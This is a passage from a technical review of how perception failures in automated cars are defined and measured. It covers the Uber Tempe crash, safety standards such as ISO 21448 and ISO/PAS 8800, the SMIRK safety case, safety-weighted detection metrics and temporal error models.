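| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
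| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system therefore did not predict that she would walk into the car's path, although it detected her for more than four seconds.

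The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if braking had immediately reached the system's limit of 7 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, within the system's limits on deceleration and how quickly deceleration could increase. A correct prediction at that point would have been early enough for the car to stop in time. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its later software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

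The system did not brake when it recognized the emergency. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second, to allow time for the system to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. By the time it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

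The delay probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. By a rough calculation, braking within the system's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to 50–55 km/h, although even this could have improved her chance of surviving.

Perception accounts for only part of the chain of causes. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, triggered by a person pushing a bicycle. The design decisions to discard an object's history and to make no provision for pedestrians away from crosswalks were closer to insufficiencies of specification. Suppressing the brakes was also a design decision, as was switching off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

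The last safeguard was the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list perception as a cause or contributing factor, so a count of perception failures based on official causes would omit this crash.

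Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Both changes would help even if the classifier were no better.

### Recalls without a broken part

US regulators can act without finding a broken part. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats a behaviour, design defect or other issue as a safety defect if the agency can associate it with a pattern of losses. The paper describes an investigation into a driving-automation system whose users had been in at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, one of them fatal. The eventual recall was based on the pattern of collisions because no one could reproduce a specific defect.

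In a more recent example, Waymo recalled about 1,200 automated taxis in May 2025 because their software made them more likely to drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had already made by then, and no parts had to be replaced. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025. A perception limitation is a plausible cause, since a chain across a driveway is thin and easy to overlook, but a car could also detect a barrier and wrongly decide that it can pass.

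### How often insufficiencies interrupt test drives

Hanselaar and colleagues attribute 69% of disengagements in test drives to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults. Recalls and crashes provide little evidence of how common insufficiencies are compared with faults.

The figures come from Fu and colleagues' study of more than 2,500 disengagements in the 2021 reports that companies testing automated cars filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. They report that insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults. The remaining 17% presumably consists of cases in which the system correctly switched itself off and reports that the researchers could not classify.

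The ratio may be too high. Fu and colleagues counted a disengagement as a fault only if the report clearly said so, and they acknowledge that the reports are often ambiguous and vary in detail between companies. They may therefore have counted some faults as insufficiencies. However, about 40% of the disengagements attributed to insufficiencies would have to be faults for the two to be equally common, so the conclusion that insufficiencies were more common is much safer than the exact ratio.

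The 69% includes poor motion planning, violations of traffic rules and mistakes about whether conditions are suitable for automated driving, as well as perception failures. The figure also doesn't measure how often insufficiencies would have caused crashes, because test drivers may take over out of caution.

Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of test drives, totaling a little over ten hours, and compared the road with the car's display of what it had perceived. They found 71 situations in which the system's output was wrong, and judged that 62 of them could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. They saw no sign of internal faults in these situations. But a viewer could easily miss a fault that did not appear on the display, and people may be more likely to publish videos of eventful drives.

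### Whether a miss violates the specification

Classifying disengagements this way requires determining whether the system departed from its specification or followed it and still behaved badly, which depends on what the specification says.

If the requirement is "detect pedestrians", every missed pedestrian violates it. A miss could then fall under ISO 26262 because it is unintended. As Koopman and Widen summarize the standard, malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent as well as failure. But no detector could meet this requirement, so it cannot distinguish good detectors from bad ones.

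If a detector is required to find at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres, a single miss does not violate the requirement. A detection rate of 99.5% does, because the detector then misses five pedestrians in a thousand when only one miss is allowed. The violation applies to the detector as a whole, since nobody could say which four of the five misses were the failures.

The makers could also require only that the software carry out the network's calculations correctly. A detector could meet that requirement and miss everyone.

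The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults", but says that they need their own measures, which complement those in ISO 26262. The standard separates insufficiencies from faults mainly by what engineers should do about them. This is a sensible way to divide the work between two standards, but it does not settle which events to count when calculating a failure rate.

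Fu and colleagues came across a borderline case in their simulations. When the graphics processor lacked the power for the workload, it could drop a video frame, and the driving software then missed one or more objects, even though the processor was not broken. Fu and colleagues treat limited computing power as a possible triggering condition, and Sämann and colleagues list inefficient use of computing resources among the insufficiencies of neural networks. But if the specification had required the software to process every frame, an engineer could reasonably call the dropped frame a malfunction.

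Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid some of this difficulty by defining perception errors relative to ground truth. On their account, a missed pedestrian is an error regardless of the requirements, and the vehicle's hazardous behaviour can count as the failure. This convention seems better for measuring reliability because a manufacturer cannot reduce its error count by weakening a requirement.

### Whether a specification can be complete enough

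Koopman and Widen have a more fundamental objection to ISO 21448. They argue that it presumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications and deal with enough hazards to make the risk reasonable before they release a car. This may be impossible if much of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare situations.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazardous situation, and a car encounters each kind once per 100 million kilometres on average. It will then encounter some hazardous situation every 10,000 kilometres on average. A company that tests for 10 million kilometres will have about 1,000 encounters, involving about 950 different kinds. Even if it fixes all 950, its cars will encounter one of the remaining kinds about every 11,000 kilometres, so the tests will have reduced the danger by less than 10%.

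The standard requires only that the remaining risk be reasonable, not that the list of hazards be complete, and it instructs developers to evaluate the risk from scenarios they do not yet know about. In the example, about 900 of the 950 kinds would have turned up only once during testing. This would be strong evidence that most kinds had not turned up at all, so the company could tell that its cars were not ready without knowing what the missing hazards were. The evaluation works only if the test drives resemble real use, and it may show that the risk is still too high without providing a practical way to reduce it.

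The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring cars after release and addressing problems that emerge. Koopman and Widen recognize that the standard allows such improvements, but object that developers are still expected to achieve reasonable risk by the first release. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, another safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which allows the initial estimate of risk to be very uncertain but requires developers to keep checking it against data from the road. Hanselaar and colleagues also expect unknown insufficiencies to remain after development, and recommend both monitoring and safeguards that work while the car is driving.

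Koopman and Widen also consider the usual idea of harm too narrow, and would extend the definition of a loss to include negative effects on society. For example, an automated taxi that stops because it is unsure what is ahead may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by automated taxis, although none definitively harmed anyone. For perception, the broader definition would give more weight to false alarms, which can cause unnecessary stops.

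### Standards for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a newer document on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 that developers should follow whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model. The specification gives more attention than those standards to how developers prepare and check training data.

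Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that developers can overlook hazards if they rely on ISO 26262 to decide which AI components matter for safety. The standard rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Hazards with low ratings are classed as QM (quality management), which imposes no special safety requirements.

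One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. Abbaspour and colleagues rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 but found that it required further investigation under ISO 21448, because it could cause severe injuries and drivers could not always control it easily.

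The standards give different results here because they treat rare situations differently. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard with this severity and controllability is rated QM only if the situation has a low or very low probability. ISO 21448, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, requires an analysis of causes whenever severity and controllability are both above their lowest classes, however rare the situation is. Many triggering conditions are rare, so a QM rating is a poor reason to exclude a detector from analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the feature's remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, so their example does not show that the feature is too dangerous.

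ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a joint technical report on functional safety and AI in industry generally, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first, additional methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A pedestrian detector would probably belong to the second class at best. The report contains only guidance, but a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to provide requirements.

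ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as a standard to be revised (stage code 90.92). It assigned this code on 14 October 2025, according to the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body, which lists the revision as ISO/AWI 21448. AWI stands for approved work item, meaning that ISO has accepted the project but not yet circulated a draft for public comment. The 2022 edition remains in force until ISO publishes a replacement.

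## Deciding when a single perception output counts as wrong

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 24 metres ahead, while a more accurate instrument measures the distance as 25 metres. Whether the report counts as an error depends on which reference testers use as the ground truth, how far they let an output differ from it (the tolerance), and whether they count only errors relevant to safety. Two teams that choose differently can get very different error counts from the same recording.

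### The reference

The people who draw the reference boxes on camera images make mistakes. Suppose they label 10,000 objects as pedestrians, but 50 are mannequins in shop windows. A detector that made no mistakes would be scored as missing 50 pedestrians, or 0.5%, while one that made the same mistakes as the labellers would get a perfect score. These labels could not be used to check whether a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians.

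An argument for safety depends on the labels. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, used theorem-proving software to check an argument that a detector's boxes, once enlarged, would always cover the pedestrian. They assumed that the enlarged boxes covered every label in the training images and, generously, that the detector would behave on the road exactly as it did on those images. The proof still failed until they added a rule of geometry (if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C) and the claim that every label covers the actual pedestrian, which nobody can prove without inspecting the labels.

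To check distances, testers usually need a second sensor, such as a precise laser scanner, which has errors of its own. If the two sensors' clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres between the two measurements. If the detector and the reference each have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 14 centimetres, and a tester who trusts the reference will attribute all of it to the detector. Shared errors are more dangerous because comparing the two sensors doesn't reveal them. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian from the car's laser scanner may also hide her from the reference scanner.

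A simulator avoids most of these problems because it records which object produced every pixel, but even simulated labels can be questionable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. In one image, the labelled box extended well below a pedestrian's visible arm, probably because of a single pixel. The detector's box was much smaller, so it counted as a false alarm, although it arguably fit what the camera could see better than the label did.

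Some questions have no correct answer to use as a label. Ladkin contrasts these vague subjects with precise ones. "How far away is the nearest solid object in this lane?" is fairly precise. "Is that a pedestrian?" is vaguer, because even a better camera would not settle whether to count someone on a kick scooter, a child in a pushchair or a passenger halfway out of a parked car.

Software that deals with a vague subject can still be accurate in Ladkin's sense. His example is a network that sorts medical scans into normal and anomalous. People judge its accuracy by experience and by how well its answers agree with expert judgements and patients' later outcomes. He divides this accuracy into translating pixels into anatomy and picking out the areas of concern. Road testers can similarly score an object's position separately from its category, since position is more precise. But they cannot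 ignore categories if the software uses them to predict movement, as Uber's did in Tempe.

Testers can also settle vague cases with a written rule. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so failing to detect a person lying on the road does not violate them. Such rules make error counts repeatable, but they do not reduce the danger to the people they exclude.

### The tolerance

For boxes, the tolerance is usually a minimum overlap, and Borg and colleagues chose the common value of 0.5 after discussing it within their team. A fixed minimum is much harder to meet for small boxes. Given the specifications of SMIRK's simulated camera, a child 1.2 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide would be about 14 pixels high and 4 or 5 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the detector's box is the right size but two pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 0.38 and the detection counts as wrong. At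 20 metres, where the child is about 18 pixels wide, the same error gives an overlap of 0.80.

An error of two pixels at 80 metres corresponds to about 18 centimetres. SMIRK's requirements allow position errors of up to 50 centimetres, so an output could meet the position requirement but fail the overlap test. In the final tests, 507 of the 512 false alarms in images of children occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for a child would be right even if the detected box overlaps too little. They also found that newcomers to the project struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could be a false alarm, and recommend training development teams on this.

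Overlap treats boxes that are too large and too small alike, but the two errors can have different consequences. Cheng and colleagues propose a geometric rule under which a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of 30 by 100 that lies inside it has an overlap of 0.75, while a predicted box of 80 by 120 that surrounds it has an overlap of 0.42. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the smaller box is correct and the larger one is a false alarm. Under the geometric rule, the smaller box is unsafe and the larger one is safe. If the car treats everything outside the predicted box as free space, it could hit the part of the pedestrian that the smaller box leaves out, but it would not hit her if it stayed clear of the larger one.

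This reasoning assumes that the car adds no safety margin of its own around detected objects. With a margin of half a metre, the smaller box might do no harm. The rule also sets no upper limit on box size, so a detector that always drew a pedestrian box around the whole image would pass whenever a pedestrian was present, but the car would never move.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy for boxes that are too small has a milder form of the same problem. They measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover its label, and enlarge every later box by the largest factors found, which are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their example. A box that exactly fitted a person 60 centimetres wide would become 114 centimetres wide, and the car might brake for someone standing safely beside the lane.

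### Functional reliability

In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues try to turn measures of this kind into a reliability figure. They argue that the hardware reliability in ISO 26262 does not suit automated driving, where one sensor serves several tasks and several sensors share one task. They propose rating each function separately, because missing a person matters more than missing a parking space. Developers would calculate this "functional reliability" from a validation dataset before release, and a future standard could set minimum values.

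Their example is the detection of pedestrians ahead of a car in a city, by a network that does not change after training. They describe its quality with three numbers:

- Precision mainly affects passengers' comfort, since false alarms cause unnecessary braking.
- Recall affects pedestrians' safety.
- Overlap affects how accurately the software can estimate distance and speed.

Si and colleagues would calculate these separately for different distances. They give braking distances of 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h, and suggest testing with objects 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away. Separate bands are clearly better than a single average, which could hide poor results at the distances where the car has to start braking. However, the suggested bands leave out pedestrians between 20 and 30 metres away, and a car at 50 km/h could not stop for most of them even if it braked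 at once. The bands also leave out anyone who steps into the road less than 10 metres ahead.

One way to combine the three numbers is a weighted sum, with weights that balance comfort against safety. Si and colleagues also define a reliability vector, which keeps the numbers apart as the coordinates of a point. A detector is acceptable only if its point lies in the region between a minimum surface and the ideal point, where all three values are perfect. The vector is the safer choice, as two hypothetical detectors show:

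| Detector | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Detector A has the higher average, although it misses four times as many pedestrians as Detector B. Requiring a recall of at least 0.90 would rule A out. Different weights could also put B ahead, but any weighted sum lets a detector make up for some missed pedestrians by raising fewer false alarms.

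For tracking, Si and colleagues compare the movement that the software estimates with the object's true movement. The average deviation corresponds to the systematic error of a measuring instrument, and the scatter around it to the random error. Suppose objects are on average 1 metre farther away than the software predicts, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the software predicts that a pedestrian is 30 metres away. Si and colleagues conclude that the pedestrian is more than 28 metres away with a probability of 99.73%. That is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean. But only a pedestrian closer than 28 metres would contradict the conclusion, so the probability is 99.87%.

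Both figures depend on the deviations being normally distributed. Si and colleagues cite evidence for this from one detector and say nobody has shown it for others. The assumption matters most for rare, large errors. If the software occasionally confused the pedestrian with a lamp post 10 metres behind her, the normal distribution would greatly underestimate how often she was closer than 28 metres.

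They leave out the usual tracking scores, partly because they believe that swapping two pedestrians' identities would not affect how the car moves. This seems too optimistic, because if one pedestrian is standing still and the other is running, a swap could give each the other's history and so a wrong predicted path.

Functional reliability is a set of proportions measured on a dataset. It does not refer to any period of operation, so it is not reliability in the usual sense.

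### Two votes out of three

Si and colleagues illustrate how a system could make up for a detector's misses. The software examines three images and accepts an object if the detector has found it in at least two. They take a detector with an average precision of 90.2%, assume that this value holds for each detection and that the images are independent, and calculate that voting raises it to 97.3%. If p is the probability of finding the pedestrian in one image, the probability of finding her in at least two of three is

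p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.734 + 0.239 = 0.973

The arithmetic is correct, but neither assumption is realistic. Si and colleagues report that this detector processes 65.8 images per second, on smaller images than those that gave the 90.2%. At that speed, 30 milliseconds pass between the first and the third image. A car at 50 km/h moves 42 centimetres in that time, and someone walking moves about 4 centimetres. The pedestrian's coat, the light and the van that half hides her are practically the same in all three images.

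Suppose that 10% of pedestrians are hard to see, and that the detector finds them in 11% of images and the others in 99%. Its overall detection rate is then 90.2%. Voting raises the rate for the easy pedestrians from 99% to 99.97% but lowers it for the hard ones from 11% to 3.4%, because one detection is no longer enough. The overall rate rises only from 90.2% to 90.3%.

Average precision also differs from the probability of finding a pedestrian. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by lowering the confidence threshold. One detector might find 90.2% of pedestrians without any false alarms and never find the rest. Another might find every pedestrian, with 9.8% of its boxes being false alarms at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 90.2%, but the probability of missing a pedestrian is 9.8% for the first and zero for the second.

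Voting can still help with errors that vary from image to image, such as those caused by a score that hovers around the threshold. Developers would have to measure misses over actual sequences of images to find out how much it helps.

### Errors that change a decision

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a model for estimating collision rates. Unlike the measures so far, it classifies perception errors by their effect on the car's decisions. It defines an error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planning software's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision in class S2 or S3, the two highest of the four injury classes in ISO 26262.

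Oboril and colleagues also distinguish errors by direction. A Type I error makes the situation look more dangerous than it is, like a false alarm or a distance that is too short. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous, like a miss or a distance that is too long. For a car following another vehicle, they count a Type II error as safety-relevant when

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

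A perception output can be counted as wrong when the perceived distance to an object is at least the distance required for safety but the actual distance is shorter. The required distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe driving. If the detector misses an object completely, the perceived distance is treated as infinite.

A simplified calculation shows how the rule works. A car is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 m/s, towards a stationary vehicle. It reacts in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², values that Oboril and colleagues use to illustrate rear-end collisions. The required distance is 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 35 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 60 metres. The distance is wrong by 5 metres in every row of this table:

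| Road | Real distance | Perceived distance | Required distance | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 57 m | 62 m | 35 m | None, since there is enough room either way |
| Dry | 32 m | 37 m | 35 m | The car does not brake when it should |
| Dry | 20 m | 25 m | 35 m | None, since the car brakes either way |
| Dry | 37 m | 32 m | 35 m | The car brakes unnecessarily |
| Wet | 57 m | 62 m | 60 m | The car does not brake when it should |

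The detector's output is the same in the first and last rows, and only the road surface makes the error relevant. Testers applying this rule therefore have to record the car's speed and the road's grip as well as the positions of objects.

If the error in the second row persists as the car approaches, the car starts its emergency stop 30 metres from the obstacle instead of 35. It travels 10 metres before the brakes act, leaving 20 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 20) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Oboril and colleagues assign a speed difference above 30 km/h to S2 or S3, so this error is severe. A 4-metre error would lead to an impact at 29 km/h, so it would be safety-relevant but not severe.

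The rule removes most errors from the count. Oboril and colleagues ran an academic detector with a recall of about 90% on 25,200 frames of recorded driving and found only three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They cautiously assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit.

The formula misses some errors that the definition covers. Oboril and colleagues give insufficient braking as an example of a safety-relevant effect, and a car that perceives a distance of 25 metres when the true distance is 20 might brake too gently. The formula does not count this error, because both distances are below the required distance.

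Whether a perception output counts as wrong also depends on the planning software. During the second in which Uber's system suppressed braking in Tempe, hardly any perception error could have changed its decision, so a tester who judged errors by their effect on that planner would have found almost no safety-relevant ones. Oboril and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a planner that follows the safe-distance formulas. It makes sense for a detector's supplier to settle on such a planner in advance, because otherwise the error count could change whenever a customer modified the planning software.

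### Requirements and results in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's perception component, with both the structured argument that it is safe enough and the supporting evidence. Few companies publish anything this detailed. SMIRK is a research demonstrator for a simplified world with clear daylight, rural roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

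When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. To avoid braking for things like traffic cones, a second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the object resembles the training data. If it does not, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of the numerical requirements from earlier research instead of deriving them from an acceptable number of collisions. Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 new images:

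| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-image sequences within 80 m contain two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images per second. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements.

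Whether the complete component passes on five-image sequences depends on which version of the requirement applies. The written requirement is that, in 99% of sequences, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most 20% of the images. Two or more misses are therefore allowed in at most 1% of sequences, but the limit in the results table is 3%. The complete component has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the table's limit but not the written one.

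For the first row, Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Dividing by the number of pedestrians instead gives 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the anomaly detector, so the detector was better than the table suggests. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector reduced false alarms from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, and the original denominator obscures the size of that increase.

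Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added over all distances, 2,546 were in the images of men. The only man in this set of images was a construction worker, and the training images had included no construction workers. The anomaly detector probably treated his unfamiliar appearance as a sign that he was not a pedestrian. The component still comfortably met the overall limits, although it had become much worse at detecting construction workers, who often work beside traffic.

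Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 58 km/h and ran towards it. The car had barely slowed down when it hit her. Perception had worked as required, so a count of perception errors would not include this collision.

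SMIRK's developers also considered false alarms in their hazard analysis. They rated the possible injuries from a missed pedestrian as more severe, but expected that the driver could brake in that case. The driver could do nothing if the car braked hard for no reason. A car without a driver has nobody to make up for a missed pedestrian, so limits on misses and false alarms that suit SMIRK may not suit a robotaxi.

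All the results come from a simulator with little visual variety, in which every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They show how to write and check numerical requirements, but they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a real road.

### Scores that give dangerous errors more weight

A yes-or-no rule treats an error just inside the limit as harmless and one just outside it as a failure. Several recent metrics instead weight each error by how dangerous it could be.

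Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that combines the geometric rule with distance. The score is the product of two parts. The first is the fraction of the labelled box that the predicted box covers in the driver's view. The second is the geometric mean of three ratios, one for each of three points on the side facing the car. Each ratio is the point's true distance divided by its predicted distance, capped at 1. (The printed formula takes a maximum here, but the explanation calls for a minimum.)

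If a truck is 20 metres away and the software places all three points 10% too far away, with the nearest at 22 metres, the distance part is 0.91. If it places them 10% too close, the distance part is 1. An ordinary position error would be the same in both cases. Averaging the result with a standard detection score adds a penalty for misses and false alarms.

The same group had earlier tested whether such scores predict crashes by running detectors in a simulated car and comparing their scores with the car's collision rate. The absolute correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, and 0.925 for the combined safety score. In a linear fit, the safety score would account for about 86% of the variation in collision rates between detectors, and mean average precision for 49%. This is good evidence that the direction of an error matters, although the exact values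 depend on the simulated planner and scenarios.

Liao and colleagues also changed detector training to give more weight to the parts of an object closest to the car. This change cut the collision rate of SparseDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path, by nearly 30%. The result is more useful to developers than a correlation because it shows they can reduce collisions by focusing training on the errors that matter.

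*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights each object by its criticality, or how necessary it is to perceive, multiplied by the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, criticality depends largely on the time until a collision. It is about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres has a criticality of 1, the maximum. The most serious case in a scene counts sixteen times and the next most serious four times, so that many easy detections cannot hide one dangerous miss. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that the score identified dangerous errors that conventional metrics missed in DeepAccident, a dataset of accident scenes.

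The severity of hitting a pedestrian depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, the formulas give a severity of about 0.60 for a 30-year-old and 0.74 for an 80-year-old. This reflects real differences in survival, but it requires a reference that includes each pedestrian's age. It also makes overlooking a young adult a smaller error than overlooking an old one, and some developers may reasonably prefer to count the two errors equally.

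The metric also accounts for errors in lane detection. Missing a car in the next lane may be harmless if the software has located its own lane correctly, but not if it is about to steer into the wrong lane.

EPSM builds on an earlier score from the same group. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) bases that score on factors such as an object's speed, distance and size and the damage that a collision could cause. The score used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to decide which objects were relevant. Gamerdinger and colleagues say that this did not give the best results in dangerous situations, which is also a reason for caution about Oboril and colleagues' rule. EPSM instead combines several measures of danger, because no single one works well in every scenario.

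*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that covers only objects relevant to planning the car's path. It compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres. If the software places the centre of a 12-metre truck correctly but gets its heading wrong by 5 degrees, the centre error is zero, but the corners are about half a metre out of place, which could make a narrow gap look passable. The metric also leaves out hidden objects, so it does not penalise a detector for missing things outside the sensors' view. But if testers apply this filter too broadly, they will also exclude a partly hidden child about to step out from behind a van.

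## When a run of errors becomes a failure

A detector that misses a stopped car in one image will often find it in the next, a tenth of a second later, and the passengers will notice nothing. If the detector misses the car for several seconds, their vehicle may hit it. A definition of failure has to distinguish these cases by stating how many errors, over what period, are too many.

### Why a single miss is usually harmless

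Most cars of this kind have a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object in successive images and estimates how it is moving. When the detector briefly loses an object, the tracker can treat the object as still present and pass on its predicted position. According to *Failing to Learn* (2017), neural-network detectors often lose objects from one image to the next even when little has moved, while some trackers can follow objects through changes of light and partial obstruction. But the tracker must eventually drop an object that is no longer detected, or the car would brake for vehicles that had turned off the road long ago.

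If the tracker gives up too, the car can still compensate by braking harder later. In an example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and another car is standing 117.5 metres ahead. The moving car plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres short. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. Suppose that it has no tracker and that its detector misses the stopped car from the start:

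| Time without detection | Distance left | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one image) | 116 m | 0.97 m/s² |
| 2 s | 87.5 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 57.5 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 6 s | 27.5 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 7 s | 12.5 m | 9.0 m/s², more than the car can manage |

For the first few seconds, the misses make the ride less comfortable but not dangerous. After about 6.9 seconds, the car can no longer stop in time.

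### Sequences and patterns of errors

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to the chain of causes in ISO 21448. A *hazardous error sequence* is a specific series of errors that makes the car behave hazardously, such as misses in images 31 to 60 of one approach. A *hazardous error pattern* describes a class of such sequences, for example by the total number of misses during an approach. A *hazardous behaviour pattern* describes a class of hazardous behaviours by the car, for example by the total time it fails to brake.

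One error sequence can cause another. If the detector keeps missing a car, the prediction software may leave the car out of its forecasts, and the planner may then choose a path that collides with it. Only the detector's errors can be checked against ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction has no ground truth, because it should cover the plausible futures and not just the one that happens. A planned action can only be compared with the desired driving policy.

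An error can last for the whole approach without becoming hazardous, so its size matters as well as its duration. If the car in the example always braked 14% less than it should, it would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps recalculating the braking it needs as the gap closes. Even if it braked only half as hard as it should, it would overshoot by less than 2 metres and stop safely. By the same formulas, it would brake this weakly if it constantly underestimated its own speed by 29%.

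### Working backwards from a collision

To find the hazardous patterns, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a method called Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE). It starts from the collision and works back towards the sensors:

1. Engineers model the scenario and the car's intended driving, and check that the car is safe when everything works.
2. They add misbehaviour to the model, such as interruptions in braking, and calculate how much of it can cause a collision and how severe the collision would be.
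3. They go back through the software one component at a time, asking which errors in a component's input would produce the misbehaviour in its output. Computer scientists call the broadest such condition the weakest precondition.
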